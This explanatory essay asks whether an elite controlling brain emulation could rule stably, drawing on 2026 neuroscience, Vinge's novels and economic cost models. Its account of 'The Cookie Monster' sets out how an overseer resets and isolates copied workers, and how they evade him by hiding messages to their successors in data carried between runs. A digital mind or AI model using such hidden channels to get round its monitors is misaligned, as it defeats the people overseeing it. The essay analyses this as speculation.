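# Could a technocratic elite that controls brain emulation keep a society stable for generations?

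## What is a brain emulation, and what would make a society with emulations stable?

A brain emulation, or upload, is a software copy of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. It would be a computer program, so whoever ran it could copy, save, speed up, inspect or delete it. A small group that alone controlled the technology might therefore have a kind of power over people that no government has had. Such a group would be a technocratic elite, meaning that its rule would rest on exclusive control of a technology and the expertise to run it. Whether it could stay in power for generations is a political question as much as a neuroscientific one, and no such society exists to study. Arguments about it draw on economics, the history of monopolies and ruling families, and fiction, chiefly Vernor Vinge's stories of the Peace Authority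 and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The difference would matter to a ruling group because a simulated official might act like the trusted original on ordinary days but not in a crisis.

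### How an emulation would be made

Mapping a brain synapse by synapse (a synapse is a contact between two nerve cells) currently always destroys it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every cell from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Electron microscopy reveals little about chemistry, such as the types of receptor at a synapse, though chemistry helps determine how strong a connection is. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve synapses and labelled proteins together.

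A wiring diagram doesn't show how neurons behave over time, so researchers also record living neurons, or stimulate some and watch the others, and fit a model to the results. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once and at single-cell resolution. Researchers hope to learn from small animals how a brain's structure predicts its activity, and then apply that to a scan of a human brain.

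The models themselves can be very simple. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used this equation for every neuron of a fruit fly:

$$\tau_m \frac{dv}{dt} = v_0 - v + g$$

Here $v$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $v_0$ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, $g$ is the input from other cells, which fades within milliseconds, and $\tau_m$, 20 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage returns to rest. When $v$ passes −45 millivolts, the cell fires and resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, $g$ in each cell it connects to rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the connection excites, or falls by the same amount if it inhibits. The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and software predicts from the images whether each connection excites or inhibits. All other parameters are the same for every neuron.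 Nothing in the equation changes with experience, so a network built only from such cells cannot form a lasting memory.

The last step is to run the model on a computer and give it a body, real or simulated, so that its outputs change what it senses next.

### Where the science stands in late 2026

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. BAAIWorm, the most complete model of the worm, connects a detailed neural network to a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one regime of behaviour, not a digital twin of the whole nervous system. The model's synapses are fixed, so unlike real worms, it does not learn.

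Most of the recent news concerns the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring map of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. A map of a male's brain followed in September 2026, this time with the nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord) still attached. The male map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

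Between those two releases, a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, dates the announcement to early March 2026 and has called for agreed standards for such claims. Eon had connected an existing brain model to an existing virtual body. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why this was not an upload. The brain model sent commands such as "walk forward" or "groom" through a few hand-picked neurons, and controllers trained beforehand did the walking and grooming. Replacing the brain model with a short script of if-then rules would have produced much the same video. After the male connectome came out, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could locate did not run a full loop from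 sensing to movement.

The October 2026 model by Minnick and colleagues is better evidence because they fitted nothing to the task. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord and put it in a simulated body among walls and odour sources. It reached 95 percent of the sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number of connections each neuron had, it reached only 18 percent, so the behaviour depends on the particular wiring. They then added a learning rule to one class of synapse in the mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells. The rule weakened these synapses when an odour coincided with a reinforcement signal. All 20 simulated flies walked to the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

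Models built from a connectome can therefore learn, at least in a limited way. But the fly model formed only one kind of memory at one kind of synapse, and the researchers supplied the reinforcement from outside. In the network as read from the images, the reinforcement signal produced avoidance even without the odour. The learning became specific to the odour only after the researchers reduced another class of synapse to 15 percent of its strength. Hand-written rules also linked the brain to the body and computed the turns. Zanichelli and colleagues say that even a minimal emulation needs features such as synapses that grow and disappear, neurons with several compartments, and interacting systems of chemical modulators. The fly model has none of these. Zanichelli and colleagues also give a scale for learning that runs from seconds through days to years, and an emulated minister would need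 to learn over years.

*科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a Janelia Research Campus model, shown at a neuroscience meeting in November, that links a fly's neural wiring to 96 leg muscles and thousands of sensory bristles. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running down from its brain showed activity like that in living flies.

Mammals are much further off. The largest dense map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain. The human equivalent is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Simulations can be far bigger than maps. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons, run in a resting state on a Japanese supercomputer in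 2025. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the size of a human brain. They derived the large-scale layout from magnetic resonance images and had the program generate the individual synapses by rule, so the network doesn't copy any particular person's brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 counting neighbouring specialities. Maximilian Schons, a co-author, writes on the survey's project page that he now finds human-scale emulation plausible within his lifetime. The fly results don't contradict this informed opinion, but they don't come close to establishing it either.

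### What control of the machines would give

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that if the science succeeds, emulations could be copied, could run faster than people and would not age or die. Any other powers would come from an emulation being a stored file and a machine that runs it.

Copying changes who has to be trusted. One good engineer or police officer becomes ten thousand as soon as there are machines to run them, and all the copies of one original form a lineage. Rulers have always had to recruit strangers to collect the taxes and command the troops. A few hundred people with emulations could fill those posts from their own number, and whoever allots the machines decides whose lineage grows. (Whether the copies would stay loyal is a separate matter.)

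A saved state is a record of an emulation at one moment, from which it can start again. Rulers could keep saved states of themselves as insurance against accident and assassination. They could also reset other emulations, which means replacing the running emulation with an earlier saved state. Resetting an official who had learned a secret or begun to have doubts would erase both, along with anything useful the official had learned since the state was saved. An interrogator could use saved states to rehearse, by starting a copy, trying an approach, deleting the copy and trying a different approach on a new one. Each copy would be hearing the questions for the first time.

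The owner of the machine can read every variable in an emulation without understanding what it does. Minnick and colleagues logged the spikes of every neuron in selected runs of a simulated fly. When they deleted the mushroom body, the fly still walked but no longer approached odours. They restored the approach by setting a single number, the balance between the outputs that favour approach and those that favour avoidance. They knew where to look because biologists had spent decades experimenting on real flies. An elite that wanted to read or edit disloyalty in a human emulation would need comparable knowledge of the human brain, and might have emulations long before it had that knowledge.

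A fast emulation can do a year's planning in days, and one that is slowed or paused can get through a decade with its opinions intact. The controller can also execute an emulation by deleting it, which requires no prison and leaves no body. But this only works if the controller holds every copy, because anyone else with a saved state could restore the emulation.

Different groups could hold these powers. The owner of the computers, for example, could pause every emulation in the country without knowing how to make one. A monopoly here means exclusive control of the scanning, models, computers or saved states needed to make or run emulations. None of these powers works directly on biological people, so the elite's power over those who have not uploaded would come only from what emulations could produce for it, such as goods, weapons and surveillance.

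The question therefore assumes that emulations work, that they behave enough like their originals for skill and loyalty to survive the scan, and that they matter economically or politically. The last assumption may be the weakest. 80,000 Hours thinks emulation is likely this century unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events. If ordinary AI already does the work emulations would do, controlling emulations might bring little power.

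Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. People's views on these questions would affect what they consent to. Someone who thinks the emulation will be a different person with their memories will see a destructive scan as death and refuse it, unless perhaps they are already dying, while someone who thinks they will survive as the emulation may pay for the scan. Similarly, an emulation that regards a copy saved this morning as itself may accept deletion tonight as the loss of a day, but one that doesn't will resist. A ruling group would need less force in a society that believed a copy is the same person, so it would have a motive to teach that belief.

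### Stable in what respect, and for how long

Stability here means a high probability that a given feature of a society persists for a stated time. People who discuss stable regimes often have different features in mind, and at least four should be distinguished. The ruling group may stay in power, as the same individuals, their copies or successors they choose. The group's values may stay the same. It may keep its monopoly on brain emulation. And social order may last, meaning that daily life goes on without civil war or collapse.

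A society can easily be stable in one respect but not in another. A ruling group can survive by giving up its original beliefs, as a revolutionary party does when it accepts private property. Order can outlast a change of rulers, and officers who overthrow the founders of a monopoly can keep it intact.

Protecting one kind of stability can also weaken another. If the rulers reset themselves every year to keep their values from drifting, they will meet each new problem with only the knowledge they had at the start and whatever notes they left themselves, and a rival who is free to learn may displace them. If they instead guard their monopoly by banning brain research and denying uploading to everyone else, the people they shut out, who are ageing and know that the rulers are not, will have a strong reason to rebel. Letting those people upload would calm the society but end the monopoly.

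A stable society can still be a bad one. 80,000 Hours lists stable totalitarianism among the worst outcomes of emulation, because rulers who neither age nor die could lock in their values for a very long time. A society that lasts a century may have done so because nobody in it could correct a mistake.

A generation is about 25 years, the time it takes one cohort of biological humans to replace another, and three or four generations make 75 to 100 years. By then, nearly everyone who remembers life before the regime is dead, as are any founders who stayed biological, so the regime has to survive without relying on its founders' prestige. The span is also short enough to compare with historical cases.

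To have a good chance of lasting for generations, a regime must keep its annual risk of falling very low. If it has a constant probability $h$ of falling in any year, its chance of surviving $T$ years is $(1-h)^T$. A risk of 1 percent a year leaves a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, and a 90 percent chance requires a risk of about 0.1 percent a year. Real risks are not constant, so these figures are only a rough guide.

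Fast emulations complicate this. Foreign invasions and failed harvests come at the same rate however fast the rulers think, but quarrels among the rulers, boredom and value drift (gradual change in what a mind or institution aims at) depend on how much life they have lived. Rulers who run at a hundred times human speed would live through 10,000 subjective years in one century. If the risk of change were one in a thousand per subjective year, their chance of reaching the end of the century unchanged would be below one in 20,000. They could run at ordinary speed instead and leave the fast work to subordinates, but the subordinates would then have more than three months to think for every day the rulers had.

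## How do Vinge's stories picture rule by those who hold a technology?

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction about how new technology affects who holds power. *The Peace War* (1984) describes a world government that depends on one weapon for its power. Two later works, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) and "The Cookie Monster" (2003), are about people who control other people's minds, though only the second involves uploading.

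### How the Peace Authority takes and keeps power

In *The Peace War*, Paul Hoehler, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, discovers how to make a "bobble", a mirrored sphere that nothing can enter or leave and that a machine can project around a distant target. The laboratory's administrators take the invention and in 1997 use it against the world's great powers, enclosing weapons, military bases and sometimes whole cities or governments. The war is short because the remaining soldiers have lost their commanders, their weapons and contact with one another. Everyone assumes that the people inside the bobbles suffocate. The victors call themselves the Peace Authority.

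The Authority then bans high-energy devices and biological research, according to Kirkus Reviews (1984). TV Tropes' fan-written page on *The Peace War* says that plagues killed more than 90 percent of humanity as the Authority came to power, and that the survivors depend on it for electricity and medicine. The Authority also encourages the former United States to stay divided into countries too small to threaten it. Fantasy Book Cafe's review adds that it bobbles rebels, as well as engineers and scientists who could rebuild advanced industry. A government with that much control over daily life seldom needs to use its weapon. When the main story opens in 2048, the Authority has ruled for 51 years, or about two generations.

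### How it falls

Hoehler escaped and now lives as Paul Naismith among the Tinkers, an underground of inventors. The Authority has the machines, but the man who understands them best is working against it.

The Tinkers have kept inventing for fifty years. The bans cover energy and biology but seem to allow much of electronics. For example, TV Tropes mentions a chess tournament where most of the players use computer aids. The Tinkers also have self-steering bullets. Naismith's apprentice Wili, a young thief with a gift for mathematics, learns to subvert the Authority's communications.

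The Authority has also misunderstood its own device. It thought the enemies it enclosed in bobbles were dead, but time stops inside a bobble until it bursts. The first bobbles last about fifty years, and the people inside come out unharmed and no older, with their weapons intact. One of the first bobbles to burst releases the crew of a military spaceplane, including an Air Force officer called Allison Parker.

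Naismith and Wili then build a better generator. The Authority's machine uses enormous power and cannot make a bobble smaller than a house. The new one needs little power, makes bobbles of any size and lets the user choose how long they last. The rebels can now attack the power plants that supply the Authority's weapon.

Facing defeat, the Authority prepares to mine a valley with nuclear weapons, shelter its own facilities inside bobbles and blow up everything else. Della Lu, until then one of its most ruthless officers, knocks the trigger out of her superior's hand.

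### Conditions for a lasting monopoly

A novelist decides who wins, so the Authority's fall is no evidence that a real one would fall. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper on what any intelligent system must be able to do, limits speculative fiction to suggesting hypotheses, which other kinds of evidence must then test. A government that lasts two centuries without incident makes a dull novel, so fiction probably contains too many successful rebellions. Vinge also needed the inventor to survive, a prodigy to turn up and the bobbles to start bursting, all within one man's lifetime. He acknowledged a similar convenience in an interview with Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, when he called the umpires who keep an alien anarchy stable in one of his early stories "magic".

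Still, the Authority's mistakes suggest five conditions that a technical monopoly might have to meet, and researchers could look for each in historical cases.

- Nobody outside the organisation can rebuild the technology. Historians can count the outsiders who had the necessary training and see how long they took to copy a secret invention.
- The bans cover every field from which a rival method could come. If past rivals usually came out of a neighbouring field that the monopolist had ignored, narrow bans won't work.
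- The rulers find the technology's faults before their opponents do.
- The technology stays expensive and conspicuous. If it gets cheaper, inspectors must watch more and smaller sites each year.
- The people who operate it keep obeying, even when the order is monstrous. Mutinies and failed coups are the obvious place to look.

A ruling group would find it hard to meet all these conditions at once. It can keep outsiders ignorant by allowing very few people to study the technology, but then fewer people will notice the technology's faults. The Authority's ignorance about bobbles may well result from its secrecy.

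The odds are also discouraging if the monopoly needs all five conditions. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding for a generation, the chance that all five hold is 59 percent for one generation and 12 percent for four. But we can't tell from the novel whether a monopoly needs all five. They all fail together in the story, so we don't learn whether the Authority could have survived the cheap generator, for example, if the inventor had been dead.

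Experiments might help test the condition about obedience. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) argue for studying people's responses to technologies that don't yet exist, sometimes by immersing them in an imagined future, but admit serious threats to the validity of such experiments. Volunteers could play officers in an organisation like the Authority, but their behaviour over an afternoon would be weak evidence of how officers who had grown up under it would act.

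### The case for the Authority

Fantasy Book Cafe describes the Authority's main aim as making sure that humanity can never again destroy itself. If states with nuclear and engineered biological weapons will sooner or later use them, somebody has to take the weapons away and control the reactors and laboratories that could produce more. According to Minor Thoughts' review of *The Peace War*, few people alive in 2048 have any memory of war. TV Tropes reads Hamilton Avery, the Authority's leader, as sincerely believing that this justifies his actions.

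The case against the Authority rests partly on what people lost under its rule and partly on who caused the emergency. The Authority blames the plagues on the last of the old governments, but most people in the novel think it released them itself to justify the bans. Fantasy Book Cafe says the Authority stopped a war that was already under way, while TV Tropes says the book all but states that the Authority started it. An outsider couldn't infer the Authority's motive from the bans, because a ban on reactors prevents both bombs and competitors. The best evidence of motive comes at the end, when the Authority has to choose between peace and its own survival and brings out nuclear weapons.

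In *The Peace War*, part of the former United States has no government, and private police companies keep order there. At the end of the novel, Allison Parker doubts that this can last and hopes to bring back something like the old American government. Her view disappointed many libertarian readers. Vinge (1987), in *Vinge explains The Peace War ending*, replied that they should have expected it of her. By her own reckoning, she had been an Air Force officer until a few weeks earlier, and she had spent her time in the future hiding from the societies she was judging. He wrote that to many people in the twentieth century, a society without a state seems as unstable as democracy would have seemed to a thirteenth-century Norman.

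This explains why Parker holds her view, but doesn't show whether she is wrong. Vinge answered her with another story, "The Ungoverned", in which a neighbouring state invades the stateless region. He conceded in the letter that the story might be "too polemical". In the 1999 interview he said he had included the invasion to add some action to a place he imagined as peaceful. He also said he found statelessness less plausible in very violent surroundings, which is close to Parker's worry.

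Parker also resembles an emulation restarted after a long pause, because she came back after fifty years with the politics of the day she was stored. Trusted officials restarted from old saved states would be just as out of date.

### How a bobble differs from an emulation

The Peace Authority's technology is a weapon, not brain emulation. A few people can operate it from a few guarded places, and it works on anyone within range, whether they cooperate or not. An emulation, by contrast, is useful to its owner only as a worker, so the owner has to put it, and probably thousands of copies, into jobs where they handle information and talk to others.

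The Authority had to worry about the loyalty of its officers, but not of its bobble generators. An elite that ruled through emulations would also have to worry about the technology, since any copy might decide to change sides, as Della Lu did. Theft would be a greater threat too. The Tinkers needed decades and a genius to make their own generator, while someone who stole an emulation's saved state and had a machine to run it on would have a trained expert at work the same day.

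### "The Cookie Monster": workers who are reset

Dixie Mae Leigh believes she has finished six days of training and is on her first day in customer support at LotsaTech, a technology company. An insulting email arrives containing secrets from her childhood, and she crosses the company's campus to find the sender. In one building she meets Ellen Garcia, a student who thinks she has a one-day job marking exams. Ellen also thinks the date is a week earlier than Dixie Mae does. In the next building they meet a second Ellen, who has spent a month on a surveillance project. They work out that a professor, Gerry Reich, scanned them during a job test and has been running copies of them ever since. He resets each group when it finishes its task, so the support staff answer every day's questions with first-day enthusiasm.

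Reich isolates his workers more strictly the longer they run. A longer run gives them more time to notice that something is wrong. The exam markers can make phone calls, but the only person they reach is another of his copies. Dixie Mae's group runs for a week without phones, and the surveillance team runs for three months without phones, email or weekends off.

Rob Lusk, the graduate student who designs the computers on which all of them exist, has the longest runs, which last a year. He is on his 1,237th. If Lusk started from nothing each time, he would make the same discoveries every year, so Reich gives him data from his previous runs. Lusk and a colleague have learned to hide a message in that data, telling their successors their history and plans. The email to Dixie Mae contains the key. She wrote its insults herself at the end of an earlier run, because she knew what would make her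 angry enough to come looking.

The hypothesis here is that resets work well for jobs that require no memory of earlier runs, but badly for research. Research builds on earlier results, so something has to pass from one run to the next, and clever researchers can hide messages in it. To catch them, a reviewer would have to understand the results about as well as the researchers do. Reich adds to his own risk by asking Lusk for an invention that might let him edit the copies' memories, because he has to describe what he wants to the people he means to use it on.

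The escape plan depends on convenient limits in Reich's technology, though. He can't read the copies' minds, which one of the Ellens says is because thoughts are scattered and idiosyncratic. She expects even ordinary surveillance to be difficult inside a large quantum computer. An owner with an ordinary computer could log everything and search the record later. Reich relies instead on what the copies write, how much work they produce, and an informer named Victor, a copy who expects Reich to merge him back into his original body. The Ellens are fairly sure that merging is impossible and that Reich has cheated Victor too.

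No one has escaped by the end of the story. Dixie Mae walks back to her desk, where she will forget the day. She still has hope because the copies think about a thousand times faster than Reich, so they can plan for a year in less than nine hours of his time.

### *A Deepness in the Sky*: Focus, and why civilisations fall

*A Deepness in the Sky* is set about 8,000 years from now, among people who have given up on artificial intelligence and uploading. *A Finite Future* (Jo Walton, 2011) explains that they call such things the "Failed Dreams". A civilisation called the Emergents uses a virus that infects the brain as a substitute. Technicians use a scanner to make the virus release chemicals in chosen places, and the victim becomes obsessed with a single speciality, such as translation or piloting. The Emergents control three planets with this technique, which they call Focus. At a distant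 star they ambush a fleet of traders, the Qeng Ho, and Focus many of the survivors. The fighting cripples both fleets, so everyone must wait decades for the Spiders, a species native to a planet there, to develop enough industry to repair the ships.

Kirkus Reviews' review of *A Deepness in the Sky* says that Focus instils "unswerving loyalty", and the Emergent leader, Tomas Nau, trusts it enough to have as his personnel chief Anne Reynolt, who was his greatest enemy before he had her Focused. But the plot depends on the difference between devotion to a task and loyalty to a master. Nau needs Focused translators to understand the Spiders. Walton's *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011) points out that the translators have been making the Spiders seem more human than they are, for reasons of their own, and that one translator, Trixia Bonsol, is secretly in contact with the Spiders.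 Nau can't check a translation without another translator. An elite that edited its emulated experts to care only about their work might have the same problem.

Other things also weaken the Emergents. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Deepness in the Sky* describes how the traders' black market slowly wears down Emergent discipline. Pham Nuwen, a legendary Qeng Ho leader living in the fleet under a false name, takes over the security systems. Readers disagree about what politics the Emergents represent, which is another reason not to take political lessons straight from the plot. Henry Farrell, commenting on Walton's second essay, objects that Vinge presents them as the natural result of redistributive liberalism, while other commenters see them as fascists or business managers.

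Pham is tempted by Focus because it could make possible the interstellar empire he has always wanted, one that would end the cycle in which human civilisations collapse and start again. He gives up the idea when he understands what Focus does to its victims. Walton reports that many readers said online that they would use Focus if it were voluntary and reversible. She thinks employers would soon hire only people who had "volunteered". Control over minds could then spread through the job market without conquest or secrecy.

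The novel's view of collapse applies to free societies as well as tyrannies. Vinge told Prometheus that he wanted to show a rich, educated civilisation, Namqem, failing without an invasion or a natural disaster. Its people keep making everything more efficient and holding less in reserve, until a small breakdown can spread. Interest groups also win special rules for themselves, which makes the society rigid, an idea Vinge took from an economist whose name he couldn't recall (probably Mancur Olson). The people of Namqem know all this and still can't stop it. When Pham hears that the government now uses every computer, even the one in a child's rattle, for law enforcement, he takes it as a sign of trouble. "So now they have to run everything," he says. Total surveillance makes the rulers responsible for every decision, and they may not be able to keep up.

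Soon after publication, members of a mailing list argued about whether any of this would happen. Wei Dai took the book's central assumption to be that no form of social organisation is stable at its level of technology. The economist Robin Hanson (1999), replying in *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, asked why a solar system couldn't then break up into thousands of small places with weak ties between them. In the novel, trade links the stars in this way, and humanity as a whole survives. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) answered in the same thread that distance protects the stars. He argued that where communication is fast, tightly organised groups that use up their reserves will outcompete cautious ones, and a plague will spread before anyone can impose a quarantine.

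If Yudkowsky is right, a secure monopoly on emulation might avoid part of the problem, because rulers without competitors can keep spare machines and idle staff. The monopoly would protect them less against rigidity. Officials and favoured lineages can collect privileges even without an outside rival, and a ruler who never dies might leave those privileges in place for centuries.

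## Could the first builders of emulations gain a monopoly?

The Peace Authority starts with a monopoly because its founders seize a finished invention that only one man understands. The first builders of emulations would probably have rivals a few months or years behind them, so to rule alone they would have to use their lead to keep those rivals from catching up. The main argument that they could comes from economics.

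### Copies and wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers a world where emulation arrives before any AI that can replace human workers. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has uploaded. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends partly on what it could earn. The copy could also borrow the money for its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

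Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and one of them uploads herself. Each copy of her pays $10 an hour for its computer and wants another $5 to live on. She can keep making copies while the wage is above $15, and each copy lowers the wage a little. Most uploaded lawyers may refuse to work for so little, but a few willing ones are enough to bring the wage down, because copies need no childhood or law school. In the end every contract lawyer, biological or emulated, earns about $15 an hour, and many of them are copies of her. Copies can also learn other trades, so Hanson expects wages to fall throughout the economy. Total wealth would still rise, and people with shares in firms that lend to emulations could stop working and get richer.

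This result depends on competition. Hanson assumes there are too many willing emulations for them to agree to keep wages up. A group that owned every emulation could make fewer copies and charge more for their work, or use them to staff its own army or government.

Hanson separately argues that an early lead could last. Scanning a new brain may cost far more than copying an existing emulation, and the first emulations would gain experience while later candidates waited to be scanned. Employers would then have little reason to pay to scan anyone new. Billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost every kind of job.

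### What a three-month lead is worth

Some economic models since Hanson's have an emulation economy doubling every few weeks. If two groups grow at the same rate and one starts $L$ months earlier, the leader is larger by a factor of

$$R = 2^{L/d}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months. A three-month lead with monthly doubling makes the leader $2^3 = 8$ times as large as its rival. In an economy growing at 3 percent a year, the same lead is worth less than 1 percent.

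A group eight times the size of its rival might outbid it for computers, hire away its staff or defeat it in a war. But the ratio stays at eight if both grow at the same rate, so the leader has to use its advantage to gain a monopoly. The rest of the world may also be larger than the leader. A group that starts with a thousandth of world output and doubles every month has less than a hundredth after three months. It needs about ten months to match what the world produced at the start, which gives governments some time to react.

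Monthly doubling also requires the supply of computers to double every month. Hanson says the emulation population could grow only as fast as factories made new brains and bodies. The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI processors, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, grows from 40 million at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later. At that rate the stock doubles about every nine months, and a three-month lead would make the leader only about a quarter larger than its rival. The leader could grow faster by buying other users' processors, but only until it had bought them all.

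### What the first emulations might cost

The same essay estimates what it would take to scan and run a human brain. Its author did many of the calculations with an AI model and calls them rough, so the results are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The scan would use expansion microscopy on about 1.2 million blocks of tissue, each a cubic millimetre. One microscope would need about 16,000 years to image them all, so finishing in a year would take 16,000 microscopes. Even this estimate assumes that engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the best existing tissue preparation, which nobody has done. Factories now make only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant types each year. The scan might cost around $4 billion and employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak.

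The builders would also have to learn how synapses change with experience. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and destroy them to measure what changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million measurements might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many the builders would need. Most of what they learned would apply to every brain, so a rival who obtained it could avoid much of the expense.

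Running one emulation at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class processors, mainly because of memory. Storing the state of all the synapses takes 3 to 5 petabytes, and each processor holds 80 gigabytes. Three petabytes would fill 37,500 processors, so the essay's central figure of 20,000 seems to depend on compressing the data. At $2 per processor-hour, an emulation using 20,000 processors would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If AI companies stopped all other work, the world's AI processors could run about 2,000 emulations at the end of 2026 and 5,000 a year later. An emulation probably could not run much faster than five times human speed, because the processors have to exchange signals so often.

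Only a government or a very large company could pay these costs, which would help to concentrate ownership. But the costs also rule out the explosive copying that is supposed to turn a short lead into a decisive one. Two hundred emulated officials would take up a tenth of the world's AI processors at the end of 2026 and cost $70 billion a year. Hanson's lawyer would never get a loan to copy herself, because an hour of the copy's work would cost at least 40 times the roughly $200 that the essay gives as the hourly cost of a senior professional.

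### If computing becomes cheap

For an emulation to run at human speed for $200 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 200, or halve seven or eight times. Better software could account for some of that drop. The essay cites a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that $10^{15}$ operations a second might be enough to match what the brain does. If engineers could reduce an emulation's computation to that level, and its memory along with it, about 15 H100s could run it for $30 an hour. The world's processors at the end of 2026 could then run more than two million emulations.

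Engineers might reduce the computing power needed by training a smaller network to imitate the full emulation. The essay suggests this could work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour but expresses much less confidence about how their beliefs and memories develop over years. A ruling group could use such an imitation of a loyal colleague to answer letters, but it couldn't count on the imitation to stay loyal.

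Cheap hardware would make a lead more valuable, because the leader could fill its posts with copies as soon as the first emulation worked. Hanson argues that delaying emulation would therefore increase inequality, since computers would keep improving in the meantime. But cheap hardware would also let more groups compete, because a company that can't afford 20,000 processors may well be able to afford 15. To keep its advantage, the early leader would then have to control the scans or the knowledge of how to turn them into working minds.

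### Emulations that arrive after advanced AI

Hanson's economics assumes that no machine can replace human workers. The 2026 essay, by contrast, predicts AI with general human abilities within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and considers emulation very unlikely to come first. It estimates that even with such AI doing the research, a human emulation would take at least six months and more plausibly over a year, because people or robots would still have to grow cells, prepare tissue and practise on mice.

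By then, emulations would have to compete with AI for computers. The 20,000 processors that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A government that used its processors for emulated engineers would fall behind a neighbour that used them for AI. The builders might also help their competitors while developing emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that making a whole emulation requires making partial ones first, and that these would give AI researchers dangerous new capabilities.

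Emulation would still be valuable for copying a particular person. A ruler might pay $350 million a year for a copy of themselves or of the one adviser they trust. According to the essay, this trust would probably be unjustified. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably alter personality, so a slightly wrong model of the brain might produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane. Developers can also inspect and test an AI model more thoroughly than a person. I think emulation might therefore help a group that already controls advanced AI keep its own members in office, but it would be a poor way for anyone else to take power.

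### Why the order of inventions matters

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg conclude that the danger from the arrival of emulation probably depends on the order in which the computers, the scanners and the neuroscience become good enough. Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Sandberg co-wrote the 2008 roadmap.

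They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. The first emulations would be expensive and few, and other people would have time to adjust or build their own while the hardware improved.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to quantify this. He generated 100,000 random scenarios for when each of the three would be ready, and assumed emulation would arrive once the last one was. He also calculated how many emulations a million dollars could run at that point.

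Hardware was the last technology to be ready in 56 percent of the successful scenarios. Everyone would then have plenty of warning, because researchers would already have emulated small animals and would be waiting for bigger computers. A million dollars would run at most one human emulation. Neuroscience came last in 35 percent. A breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after years of apparently little progress, and computers might already be cheap enough to run huge numbers of copies. In the model's extreme cases, a million dollars runs billions of emulations, though Sandberg is unsure how plausible these cases are. Scanning came last in 8 percent, and a few scanned brains might then become the templates for a whole population.

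Sandberg warns that the model largely combines his own guesses. When he used a different record of past computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 percent of scenarios and hardware in 32 percent. Hanson complained in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* that the model has the cost of computing soon reach a permanent floor. Without a floor, computers could be even cheaper by the time of a late breakthrough. In his revised paper, Sandberg tries a curve without a floor and reports that his conclusions don't change drastically.

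A more general reason to expect a jump comes from *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of a book by Nick Bostrom. Most technologies improve gradually because people have to design them, whereas emulation would copy a design that evolution has already finished. The discussion compares this to picking the lock on another civilisation's store of advanced machines, where years of improving the lockpicks yield nothing until the door opens.

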